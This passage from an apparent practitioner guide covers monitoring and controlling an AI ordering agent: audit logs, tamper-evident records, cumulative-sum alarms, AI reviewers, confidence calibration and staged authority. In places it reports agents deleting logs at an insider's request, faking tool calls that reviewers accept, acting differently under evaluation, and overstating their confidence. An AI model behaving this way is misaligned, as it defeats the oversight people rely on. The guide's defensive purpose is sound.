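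The Act's *Annex III* lists high-risk uses of AI, including some in hiring and managing workers, education, credit scoring of individuals, critical infrastructure, policing and migration. The Act also classifies as high-risk certain AI systems that are products covered by EU safety law or serve as safety components in them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the date from which Article 14 applies to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through product law. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

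An agent that only orders stock would not normally fall under Article 14. Annex III does not list purchasing, and under the 2026 regulation, systems meant solely for automation, efficiency or optimising performance do not perform a safety function. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* bases classification on the intended purpose that the provider specifies, so a new use can change the classification. If the retailer adopted a version of the agent designed to allocate warehouse tasks according to each worker's behaviour, it would probably be high-risk, because Annex III lists this use.

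## Monitoring an agent's actions and results

Caps and approvals can stop a bad order before it reaches the supplier, and monitoring finds the ones that got through. If the retailer's quantity cap doesn't convert packs to bottles, the purchasing system accepts every faulty line, and only monitoring can then reveal the pack fault.

Checks before an action also cannot catch problems that begin after the action starts. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, compared several safety systems for simulated robots. Those that checked actions only beforehand detected none of the violations that arose during an action. A separate program that monitored actions as they ran detected 61.3% of these violations and missed the rest.

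### What to record

The retailer needs a record of every order the agent attempts, including those the purchasing system rejects. The record for one faulty shampoo order might look like this.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | Ordering agent, release 14, with the versions of its model and instructions |
| On whose behalf it acted | Head of purchasing, for the task "restock shop 31" |
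| Inputs | The shop has 4 bottles and sells 12 a month; the catalogue lists a pack of 12 for $150 |
| Tool and parameters | Create purchase order: shampoo, quantity 12 |
| Rule that allowed it | Quantity cap, version 7: usual quantity 12, new quantity 12 |
| Result | The supplier accepted 12 packs for $1,800 |

An investigator could find both mistakes from this record. The agent ordered 12 packs of 12 bottles, and the check on the cap compared a number of bottles with a number of packs. The investigator could also use the agent's version to find out whether the trouble began with an update.

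The rule's version matters because somebody will correct the cap, and an investigator who read only the corrected rule would wonder why it hadn't stopped the order. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore keep every version of a definition and link each record to the version that applied. The retailer could also use this link to find every order that version 7 let through.

The inputs should include what each tool returned, because the agent may use a different value from the one it received. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave eight models a calculator that sometimes returned wrong answers. The models often replaced a wrong answer with their own without calling the calculator again. This stopped the error, but a detector that looked for repeated calls found no evidence of checking. An agent could replace a correct pack size with a wrong one in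 the same way, and the retailer would notice only if it had recorded both values.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents' long reasoning and repetitive context produce large logs in which useful information is hard to find. Records like the one above, at two kilobytes each, would take up only 40 megabytes a day. If the model read 200 kilobytes of text for each record, keeping all of that text would take four gigabytes a day. The retailer could keep the short records for years and the full text for a few months.

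### Keeping the agent out of its own log

An agent that can edit its log may unintentionally destroy the evidence of a mistake. In a hypothetical case from the six agencies, an organisation lets an agent write to any file so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

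The agent should not write the original entries either. During the pack fault, it would record an order for 12 bottles. The purchasing system should write each entry from the request it received, and the result should come from the supplier's confirmation. The retailer can store the agent's own account separately and compare it with these entries, which would expose the fault in this case because the supplier's confirmation would show 144 bottles.

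Oswal and Cadeddu apply the same reasoning to companies. A log that a company writes, stores and displays about its own conduct is good enough for debugging but weak evidence in a dispute. Their system gives each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the earlier entries, and signs the result with a secret key. If anyone changes an old entry, the hashes after it no longer match. An operator who controlled both the database and the key could still rewrite the whole history, but a copy exported earlier would reveal the change. The retailer could get much of this protection by sending a daily copy of the log to an account that neither the agent nor the engineers who run it can alter.

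### Actions, patterns and business results

A fault can show up in a single action, a pattern across many actions, or the results for the business. The table shows how soon each would reveal the pack fault, assuming deliveries take two days and shops take another week to return surplus goods.

| What the retailer watches | Sign of the pack fault | Time until it shows | Excess orders by then |
|---|---|---|---|
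| Single actions | One line orders 144 bottles for a shop that needs 12 | Seconds | $1,650 |
| Patterns over time | Spending rises | One to five hours | $27,500 to $137,500 |
| Stock cover | Deliveries would last a year | Two days | $1.32 million |
| Returns | Shops send goods back | Nine days | $5.9 million |

Checking single actions is fastest, but it finds only errors visible in one order. If the agent added 5% to every order, a $150 line would cost $157.50, which no buyer would question, but the retailer would overspend by $150,000 a day. Similarly, a refund agent might approve only claims that look reasonable but send most of the money to a few customers.

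Business results take longest to change, but they don't depend on the agent's understanding of its task. One such result is stock cover, the time that current stock would last at the usual rate of sales. The shop with four bottles of shampoo has about ten days' cover before the delivery and more than 12 months' cover after it. The retailer could see this increase sooner by counting goods on order, provided it took the number of bottles from the supplier's confirmation.

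Cancellations can also give an early warning. At the Andon café, a weekly count of the agent's urgent cancellations would have pointed to its ordering problems. But stock cover, returns and cancellations also change for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as bad weather or a rival's sale, so they are better for detecting a problem than for identifying its cause.

### Detecting a persistent change with a cumulative-sum chart

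The retailer's spending averages $125,000 an hour, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual hour-to-hour variation) of $15,000. The pack fault raises the average by $27,500, to $152,500. About one normal hour in 30 is at least that expensive, so one such hour is weak evidence of a fault. Several in a row are much less likely to be chance.

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum chart in 1954 to combine evidence of this kind. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, sets out the method, which has four steps for the retailer:

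1. Subtract the normal $125,000 from the hour's spending.
2. Subtract an allowance of $13,750, half the increase that the retailer wants to detect.
3. Add the result to a running sum, and reset the sum to zero if it falls below zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold of $60,000, or four standard deviations.

As a formula, with S(t) for the sum after hour t and x(t) for that hour's spending:

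S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − $125,000 − $13,750)

In normal operation, the allowance lowers the sum by an average of $13,750 an hour, so the sum stays near zero. During the fault, the sum rises by an average of $13,750 an hour and should pass $60,000 in the fifth hour. In the invented readings below, the fault begins at 6 p.m.

| Hour ending | Spending | Change after allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
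| 4 p.m. | $142,000 | +$3,250 | $3,250 |
| 5 p.m. | $131,000 | −$7,750 | $0 |
| 6 p.m. | $118,000 | −$20,750 | $0 |
| 7 p.m. | $149,000 | +$10,250 | $10,250 |
| 8 p.m. | $161,000 | +$22,250 | $32,500 |
| 9 p.m. | $136,000 | −$2,750 | $29,750 |
| 10 p.m. | $157,000 | +$18,250 | $48,000 |
| 11 p.m. | $160,000 | +$21,250 | $69,250: alarm |

The chart also estimates when the fault began, which is just after the sum was last at zero. Here that is 6 p.m., so a buyer would know which orders to check first.

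The retailer can estimate the chart's performance with an approximation that the statistician David Siegmund published in 1985. Let k be the allowance and h the threshold, both in standard deviations, and let b = h + 1.166. The average number of hours before an alarm is then about

(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) ÷ 2k²

In normal operation, k is 0.917 and b is 5.166, which gives one false alarm about every 7,700 hours, or 10 months. For a fault, subtracting the size of the increase (1.833 standard deviations) from k makes it −0.917, which gives a detection delay of about five hours. By then, excess orders have reached roughly $137,500.

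A simpler rule would raise an alarm whenever one hour's spending exceeded $170,000, three standard deviations above normal. It would take about eight hours on average to detect the fault and raise a false alarm about once a month. According to Bourazas, a chart with an allowance of half the expected change has the shortest detection delay of any chart with the same false-alarm rate.

These figures assume that each hour's spending is independent of the last, but busy hours tend to follow busy hours. In an example from Bourazas, where half of each reading's deviation carries over to the next, false alarms come every 38 readings instead of every 200. The usual remedy is to forecast each reading and chart the difference between the forecast and the actual figure. The retailer could base its forecast on the same hour and weekday in earlier weeks, but not on the agent's own forecasts. It also needs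 a second chart for unusually low spending, because an agent that orders too little would never trigger this one.

### Why a company-wide total hides the fault

As with the spending ceilings, the fault shows sooner in the affected supplier's figures than in the total. It adds $27,500 an hour to both, but the total also includes the ordinary variation in spending with every other supplier. Hourly spending with the affected supplier rises from $2,500 to $30,000. Even if the standard deviation of that spending were $1,000, the increase would be more than 27 standard deviations, and a chart for this supplier would raise an alarm within the first hour.

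However, more charts produce more false alarms. If the retailer ran a chart for each of 300 suppliers with a threshold of four standard deviations, it would get nearly one false alarm a day. Doubling the threshold to eight would cut this to about one every four and a half years by Siegmund's formula, and the chart would still detect the pack fault in the first hour. In practice false alarms would be more frequent, because orders to a single supplier are lumpier than the formula assumes.

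The company-wide chart is still necessary for faults that affect many suppliers slightly. An extra 5% on every order adds only $125 an hour at this supplier, too little to notice, but $6,250 an hour across the company. The chart designed for the pack fault would take about two weeks to detect that increase, by which time excess orders would reach $2.1 million. A small fault can therefore cost more than a large one before anyone finds it. A second company-wide chart, with an allowance of $3,125 and a threshold of about $217,000, would detect the increase in about 64 hours with the same false-alarm rate, limiting the excess to $400,000.

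The retailer can't chart every grouping, so it should choose those in which an error is likely to be concentrated. Grouping by supplier is a good choice because each supplier has its own pack sizes and prices. After an update, it would also be useful to chart spending by agent version, especially if the old version still handles some shops.

### AI models as reviewers

People can read only a small part of an agent's log, but a second AI model can read all of it. The second model's usefulness depends heavily on what it sees and what it is instructed to check.

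*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested reviewers on a simulated customer-support desk, using 100 correct cases and 300 copies that each contained one error. Some errors left the agent's reply unchanged, such as refunding the right amount without the required eligibility check. When a fairly small model saw only the customer's request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these errors, depending on their type. But it flagged the matching correct cases just as often, so its flags did not distinguish the errors from correct work.

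When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden errors and none of the 100 correct cases. It was much worse at noticing promises that the agent had invented in its reply. Of the four such sentences tested, the model flagged one every time but the other three in only one of 42 cases. A smaller model was useless as a reviewer because it flagged every correct case.

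Reviewers do worse on less orderly work. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested them on agents that do research, and the best scores were 54.5% for finding faults in the use of tools and 45.7% for faults in reasoning. *OmniStepBench* (2026) checked favourable verdicts from an AI reviewer and found 143 that the evidence didn't support. In many of these cases, the reviewer took plausible text as proof that the agent had finished the work. For example, an agent might write text that looks like a tool call without making one. A reviewer of purchase orders should therefore see the supplier's confirmation as well as the agent's statement that it placed the order.

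A reviewer that looks at one step at a time may also miss errors that span several. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, using simulated conversations with a Singapore coffee brand. In one conversation, a customer who already has drinks in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm the order. To judge the confirmation, the reviewer has to connect it with the allergy and the contents of the cart. In one batch, the automatic system caught two of the nine recurring faults that human reviewers found. People also missed defects. When two people independently checked 80 conversations, one found 15 defects and the other nine, with eight in common.

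To limit computation, Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code runs a quick filter and carefully reviews only the actions it flags. The filter alone wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the careful review reduces this to 0.4%, but the share of overeager actions that get through rises from 6.6% to 17%. At those false-alarm rates, the retailer's 20,000 daily lines would produce 1,700 unnecessary warnings with the filter alone, or 80 with both steps. Anthropic says the reviewer uses a small number of extra tokens, the units of text that a model processes, for each tool call.

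Even a mediocre reviewer could be worthwhile for the retailer. Ordinary errors on routine lines cost it about $6,000 a day. If a model charged one cent per line and buyers spent $2 on each of 80 false alarms, the reviewer would cost $360 a day. It would pay for itself by catching 6% of errors early enough to prevent the loss. False alarms matter more than the model's fee. Mohammadi notes that 100 correct cases are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. At that rate, the retailer would get 720 false alarms a day, and the reviewer would have to catch 27% of errors to pay for itself.

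The retailer should test a reviewer on its own orders before relying on it. Following Mohammadi's method, the retailer could take a few hundred correct records, make a copy of each with one error, and compare how often the reviewer flags the originals and the copies. The errors should include wrong pack sizes, since a reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent could share the agent's misunderstanding of them.

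### Why teams of agents check less

Some deployers divide a job among several agents, hoping each will notice the others' mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams often noticed fewer problems than one agent working alone.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose. The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running the same model. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

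With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five or less with the remaining two. Greater capability didn't always widen the gap. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

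Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or fix it once they noticed. Many worked only on the part they had been given. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. In the news task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not control them, so even the sepsis result does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

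Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most effective change was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent. It also closed most of the gap in the news task, except with Claude Opus 4.6, which remained eight points behind.

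The study covered only Claude models, and its tasks forced a choice between safety and business goals, which most purchasing decisions don't. Still, the retailer could easily reproduce the problem by having one agent forecast demand, another choose quantities and a third send the orders. The forecast of 12 bottles would be right and the order would go out correctly, but no agent would be responsible for how much shampoo arrived. The retailer could make one agent responsible for comparing orders with shops' needs, in bottles, and let it hold suspicious orders. This agent would not need the power to change orders, and it should report to a person.

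### Getting an alert to someone who can act

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, an AI reviewer's warnings about an agent had no effect on whether the agent's conversations passed. The reviewer noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the confirmation of orders, but the reviewer could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. It marked down tone of voice in 113 of the 114 cases. The system that decided whether a conversation passed did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, so all 220 passed.

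In an earlier batch, the same system passed all 100 conversations even though people found 23 defects in them. A dashboard with no failures is therefore evidence that an agent is working well only if the deployer has checked that known faults trigger an alert. A chart that has stopped receiving data can look just as reassuring, so missing data should also trigger an alert.

The retailer's company-wide chart triggers an alarm at 11 p.m. on Friday. If the alarm goes to the purchasing team's inbox and nobody reads it until 8 a.m. on Monday, the fault adds another $1.57 million of excess orders, or $6,875 every 15 minutes. The alarm should instead ring the phone of whoever is on duty, and that person needs permission to pause the agent and a working login to do it. If nobody responds within 15 minutes, the system should call someone else.

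The person who answers may know little about shampoo, so the alert should contain the facts needed for a decision:

- Spending with this supplier is $30,000 an hour, compared with the usual $2,500.
- The increase began at about 6 p.m. and affects some 17 orders an hour.
- A typical order is for 12 packs, and the usual quantity is one.
- The head of purchasing's phone number and the control that pauses orders to this supplier are below.

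The monitoring system should send the alert directly, not through the agent, which might summarise it wrongly or explain it away. The six agencies also recommend letting some alerts automatically pause an agent or restrict its permissions, which requires the owner to write rules beforehand.

An alert about a twelvefold jump in spending justifies a phone call at night, but one about a slow rise in returns can wait for the purchasing team's morning meeting. The owner should review how many calls turn out to be false alarms, because people woken for nothing every week will start to ignore the phone.

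## Matching the agent's authority to evidence of its reliability

The head of purchasing can use the records from approvals and monitoring to see how often the agent is right and decide whether to give it more freedom or less. Trust calibration means keeping people's reliance on an agent, and the authority they give it, in line with this evidence.

### Trust and authority

Much of the research on trust calibration concerns older machines, such as autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trust is well calibrated if it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it when they shouldn't. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated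 navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads people to reject useful help, as operators at some paper mills did with automated controllers.

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. A buyer who doubts the agent may still approve its orders because 150 more are waiting. They also note that trust can be more or less specific. A buyer who has watched the agent reorder shampoo correctly for a year has good reason to trust it with shampoo, but little reason to trust it with a new supplier's contract.

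The organisation decides how much authority an agent has, and that decision need not follow anyone's trust in the agent or even the agent's ability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. They define five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who watches it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also defines five levels, based on how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept. At the highest level, people only set policies, and the paper treats failures as failures of governance rather than task errors.

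An agent's authority often depends on how much one person trusts it. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval about twice as often as new users, probably in part because they have come to trust it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic, which sells the models, thinks they could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. A programmer can reasonably decide this way for their own project, but a retailer should not let each buyer's confidence in an agent determine how much the agent may spend.

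### Four stages of authority

A deployer can increase an agent's authority in four stages. The table shows how the retailer might do this for routine orders, using thresholds it would set itself.

| Stage | What happens to the agent's orders | What permits the next stage | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The retailer records them and compares them with buyers' orders, but sends none | 3,000 comparisons in which the agent makes no more errors than the buyers | Nothing, but a repeated error keeps it here until engineers fix the cause |
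| Approval of every action | A buyer accepts or rejects each one | 3,000 reviews with no more than 20 errors, by buyers who also catch most fake errors | The same mistake on two orders |
| Sampled review | They go out within the caps, and buyers check 200 a day | Three months with few errors in the sample and no unexplained rise in stock or returns | Four errors in one day's sample |
| Action within limits | They go out within the caps, and buyers check 20 a day | Nothing further; the owner renews this authority every six months | A confirmed alarm from monitoring, or a change that the old evidence doesn't cover |

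Shadow running would expose the pack fault, because a buyer would enter one pack where the agent entered 12. However, when the two disagree, the buyer may be the one who is wrong. If buyers get 1% of lines wrong and the agent gets 0.5% wrong, for unrelated reasons, they will disagree on about 1.5% of lines, and the buyer will be at fault two-thirds of the time. Someone therefore has to check each disagreement against the supplier's catalogue.

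Shadow running also cannot show how the agent responds to the results of its own orders. The stock figures it sees reflect what the buyers ordered, so nobody learns whether it would order again if a delivery was late. Having buyers approve the agent's real orders would show this, but it saves no labour because a three-minute review takes as long as placing the order. The retailer might therefore start by using approvals for 1,000 of its 20,000 daily lines.

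*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes similar stages, which an agent passes through separately for each skill. Weber and Taneja both work for Pheo, a company that develops such a system. An agent advances only if reviewers correct a small enough share of its work, that share is lower than it was three review periods earlier, and a person signs off. If the quality falls, the system demotes the agent automatically. An agent that has never needed a correction would never advance, because it cannot improve on its record. The retailer should therefore require a low error rate but drop the requirement to improve.

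Weber and Taneja also recommend testing reviewers with planted errors, since a low correction rate may mean only that reviewers have stopped checking carefully. Their pilot measured the quality of an agent's answers, so it provides no evidence on whether these promotion rules work.

### How many clean decisions are enough

Suppose reviewers check n independent decisions and find no errors. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

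(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent makes n decisions without an error, its error rate is probably below 3/n. After about 300 such decisions, the rate is probably below 1%, and after about 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%. An agent that gets 1% of its decisions wrong would still get 300 in a row right about one time in 20. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

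Requiring a perfect record can keep a good agent from being given more authority. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making 300 decisions without a mistake. A longer test that allows some errors is fairer. For example, the retailer could require no more than 20 errors in 3,000 reviewed decisions. An agent that reaches that standard gives the retailer 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%, and an agent with a 0.5% error rate would pass this test 92% of the time.

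These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share q, the bound rises to 3/(q × n). After 300 decisions in which reviewers found no errors, the bound is 1.4% if they catch 70% of errors, and 7.4% if they catch 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

The amount of evidence the retailer needs depends on the stakes. Under the earlier rule, review pays for itself when p × q × L exceeds c, where L is the loss from an error and c is the cost of a review. The agent can therefore go unreviewed once the upper bound on p is below c/(q × L), which requires

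n = 3L/c

The catch rate cancels out because careless reviewers provide weaker evidence but are also less worth paying for. The table applies the formula to the retailer's decision register.

| Decision | L | c | Clean reviews needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder a stocked item | $60 | $2 | 90 | Minutes |
| Use another approved supplier | $150 | $4 | 113 | Just over two days |
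| Order more than three times the usual quantity | $900 | $4 | 675 | A week |
| Add a new product | $3,000 | $20 | 450 | Three months |
| Accept a new supplier | $40,000 | $50 | 2,400 | 23 years |

The agent would probably make at least one mistake in a week of large orders. At the register's 5% error rate, reviewers who caught 70% of errors would find an error in about one of every 29 orders. A person should continue to handle new suppliers, as in the register.

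### Why a clean record can overstate safety

Ninety reviews are far too few in practice, even for routine orders, because errors can share a cause. Suppose the agent places 3,000 order lines without an error, spread across 30 suppliers. If it reads a given supplier's pack sizes either always correctly or always incorrectly, those lines amount to only 30 tests. The upper bound on the error rate is then 3/30, so the agent might misread pack sizes for up to 10% of suppliers, or 30 of the retailer's 300.

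Usually, errors at the same supplier are only partly related. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of decisions:

effective n = n/(1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of lines per supplier and r is the correlation between errors at the same supplier. With 100 lines per supplier and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 lines give about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the upper bound is 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Checking ten lines from each of 300 suppliers would therefore provide much better evidence than checking 100 from each of 30.

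A large share of easy cases can also hide a weakness. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on 98% of lines but gets a fifth of the other 2% wrong, perhaps because they involve promotions. Its overall error rate is 0.4%. A random sample of 300 lines would contain only about six of the difficult ones, and reviewers would have a 30% chance of finding no errors. If promotions made up 10% of lines in December, the error rate would rise to 2% even though the agent had not changed. The retailer should sample and evaluate the agent's work on promotional orders separately.

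No realistic number of reviews can rule out a rare but ruinous error. To show that a $5 million mistake happens less than once in 10 million lines, the retailer would need 30 million clean lines, or about four years of orders. It has to rely on caps instead. Formal tests are also less reliable because some models can detect that they are being evaluated and may then behave differently, as Tomašev and colleagues note.

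### Whether agents know when they are wrong

Reviewing an agent's work would take much less effort if the agent could ask for help whenever it was likely to fail. This requires its stated confidence to match its real chance of success. Two studies from 2026 compared agents' stated confidence with their actual success on programming and computer tasks.

| Model | When it stated its confidence | Predicted success minus actual success |
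|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After the work | 38 points (73% against 35%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After the work | 55 points (77% against 22%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After the work | 34 points (61% against 27%) |
| GLM-5.2 | Before starting | 13 to 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Before starting | 22 to 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Before starting | 38 to 41 points |

The first three rows come from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave agents 100 difficult programming tasks and had a second agent, running on the same model, estimate the probability that each finished solution was correct. Across all the methods they tried, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher. A rule that sent work to a person only when the estimate fell below 70% would therefore have missed most failures.

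Asking the second agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. It also more than doubled the cost of each estimate, from $0.23 to $0.52. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence in good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so it didn't help tell them apart.

The other three rows come from *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), which compared GLM-5.2, a large model, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A retailer that switched to a smaller model to save money could not keep its old confidence threshold.

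An agent's confidence can still help rank decisions by risk. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models on research questions that required many searches. They measured how often a model gave a successful attempt higher confidence than a failed one; guessing would score 50%. The score was 85% at the end of the work but no more than 60% halfway through. The researchers think this is because agents often abandon one line of search for another, so their early confidence concerns a path they later leave.

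In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the same measure was only 51% to 58% for ordinary reviews of finished solutions. The studies used different models and tasks, and a plausible program may be harder to judge than an answer the agent has looked up. The retailer would have to find out which result is closer to its own agent's. If stated confidence does rank the agent's orders well, the best time to ask for it is after an order is complete but before it goes out.

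Confidence scores can be inaccurate as percentages even when they rank cases well. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all three of its methods overstated the chance of success, and concluded that the scores need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities. The retailer could recalibrate its scores by comparing past ones with results. If orders with 90% confidence were correct 80% of the time, the retailer would treat a 90% score as an 80% chance of being correct.

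Checks outside the model can make up for poor self-assessment. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software-engineering agents overlooked the error when reasoning in 76% of cases, yet solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages alerted them. Agents that operated a computer usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks because they got less useful feedback. Seeing the supplier's confirmation of 144 bottles would likewise help the ordering agent.

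Most of these tasks were much harder than reordering shampoo. An agent that gets 99.5% of routine lines right can be overconfident by at most half a percentage point on average. But it could still be as confident in the 100 lines it gets wrong each day as in the 19,900 it gets right. Its confidence should therefore be used only to add reviews when it is low, never to remove them.

### Changes that make evidence out of date

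Evidence of an agent's reliability can remain accurate but stop applying when conditions change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. If prices begin to swing violently, those results no longer show that the agent can trade safely.

The retailer can decide in advance how much evidence each kind of change affects.

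| Change | What the old evidence no longer covers | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | Potentially every decision | Repeats shadow running, then sampled review |
| New tool | Actions that use the tool, alone or with older tools | Starts those actions at shadow running |
| New supplier or pack size | Orders from that supplier | Has buyers approve the first orders |
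| New season | Products whose sales change | Checks more of those orders, using last year's sales as a guide |

*Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* (Saxena) describes purchasing agents that depended on outside companies' models and APIs. A vendor could update a model or change the format of an API's replies without warning, and the institution might not notice until something went wrong. The retailer should therefore watch for changes in the versions it records, or have its contracts require vendors to give notice of changes.

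Repeating every stage after every update would be slow. At 200 reviews a day, checking 3,000 lines takes 15 days, so an agent whose model changed monthly would be under review half the time. The retailer can shorten the review by giving the new version the inputs from old orders and comparing its choices with the correct ones, while the old version continues to place real orders. This works only if the model's provider keeps the old version available. Old orders also can't show how the new version will handle a type of supplier the retailer has never used.

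### Authority that grows without a decision

Many small permissions can also give an agent more authority than the evidence of its reliability supports. Saxena describes payment agents that began by flagging unusual transactions for people to handle. Staff relaxed the confirmation requirements because the agents were reliable, raised their thresholds because the business case was clear, and connected them to new APIs for new uses. Each step was reasonable, but eventually the agents had high-risk powers under rules written for a cautious pilot 18 months earlier.

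Joshi and colleagues call this "authority creep" and describe it as one of the dominant failures in practice. Their source is Saxena's article, which is based on conversations with banks and payment networks but doesn't name them or give a count. The article also promotes a risk-classification tool from Saxena's employer, the Responsible AI Institute. The pattern is plausible, but nobody has shown how common it is.

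Small increases add up quickly. Suppose the retailer's agent may order up to three times the usual quantity, and a manager raises the limit by 25% whenever buyers complain about delays. After seven increases, the limit is more than 14 times the usual quantity, and the twelvefold orders caused by the pack fault pass without a hold, even though nobody decided to allow orders that large.

To prevent this, the owner should compare each proposed limit with the one they last approved after a full review, not with last month's. Joshi and colleagues suggest storing the limit as a formal rule, so that raising it can require approval from a higher authority. Saxena recommends reclassifying an agent's risk whenever its powers, tools or access to data change materially.

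### Tying authority to current evidence

In November 2026, Shajari proposed a system that would adjust an agent's authority continuously. The organisation first sets a ceiling on what the agent may do. The system then works out how much of that authority the current evidence supports:

1. It checks whether each piece of evidence is still valid and still applies to the current model, tools and conditions.
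2. It determines which claims about the agent the remaining evidence supports, such as "this version uses its tools reliably".
3. It applies the organisation's policy to those claims and sets the agent's permissions, spending limits and need for approval, always within the ceiling.
4. It gives the new permissions a version number, and an enforcement point refuses any action authorised under an older number.

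The version number matters when an order has to wait. The retailer's system might authorise an order at noon and then reduce the agent's authority at 12:05. If the order were still in a queue at 12:10, the system would not process it until it had been rechecked under the new limits.

If the shampoo supplier switched from single bottles to packs of 12, this system could treat the old evidence about shampoo orders as out of date and require a buyer's approval. But someone would first have to record that the evidence depended on the pack size. Shajari acknowledges that finding missing dependencies and detecting unknown changes are still unsolved problems.

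Shajari tested a prototype in trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored an agent's authority as conditions changed, ignored irrelevant changes and rejected outdated orders. The tests did not cover gradually increasing an agent's authority or agents that learn while they work, so they better support using the system to restrict an agent's authority than to expand it.

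### Slow promotion and quick demotion

Promotion should usually take longer than demotion, because it takes thousands of clean decisions to show that an agent is reliable but only a few errors to cast serious doubt on it. If the retailer's agent gets 0.5% of lines wrong and buyers catch 70% of errors, they will find four or more errors in a day's sample of 200 lines only about twice a year by chance, so when it happens, something has probably changed.

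Unnecessary approval also costs much less than a missed fault. If the retailer suspects a problem with the shampoo supplier, having buyers approve the supplier's 400 daily lines costs $800 a day, whereas the pack fault on those lines would lose the retailer about $198,000 a day. Approval is therefore worthwhile even if the chance of a real fault is only about one in 250, provided that buyers see the quantities in bottles and can recognise the fault.

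But promoting the agent slowly is expensive. A buyer costs $2.60 a line and the unreviewed agent costs $0.30, so keeping all 20,000 daily lines with buyers for an extra month would add up to $1.38 million in costs, more than twice the loss from the 72-hour pack fault.

The retailer can avoid much of this cost by promoting the agent early but capping how many lines it handles, which limits the damage from errors that the tests missed. If the agent handles only 1,000 lines a day and the pack fault affects 2% of them, excess orders grow by $33,000 a day instead of $660,000.

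Demotion becomes harder as the agent takes over more work. Approving all 20,000 lines at three minutes each would take about 125 buyers, whom the retailer would no longer employ. Where possible, the retailer should therefore demote the agent only for the affected supplier or type of order. If a model update caused the problem, the retailer should go back to an earlier version. An emergency may require withdrawing the agent's access altogether.

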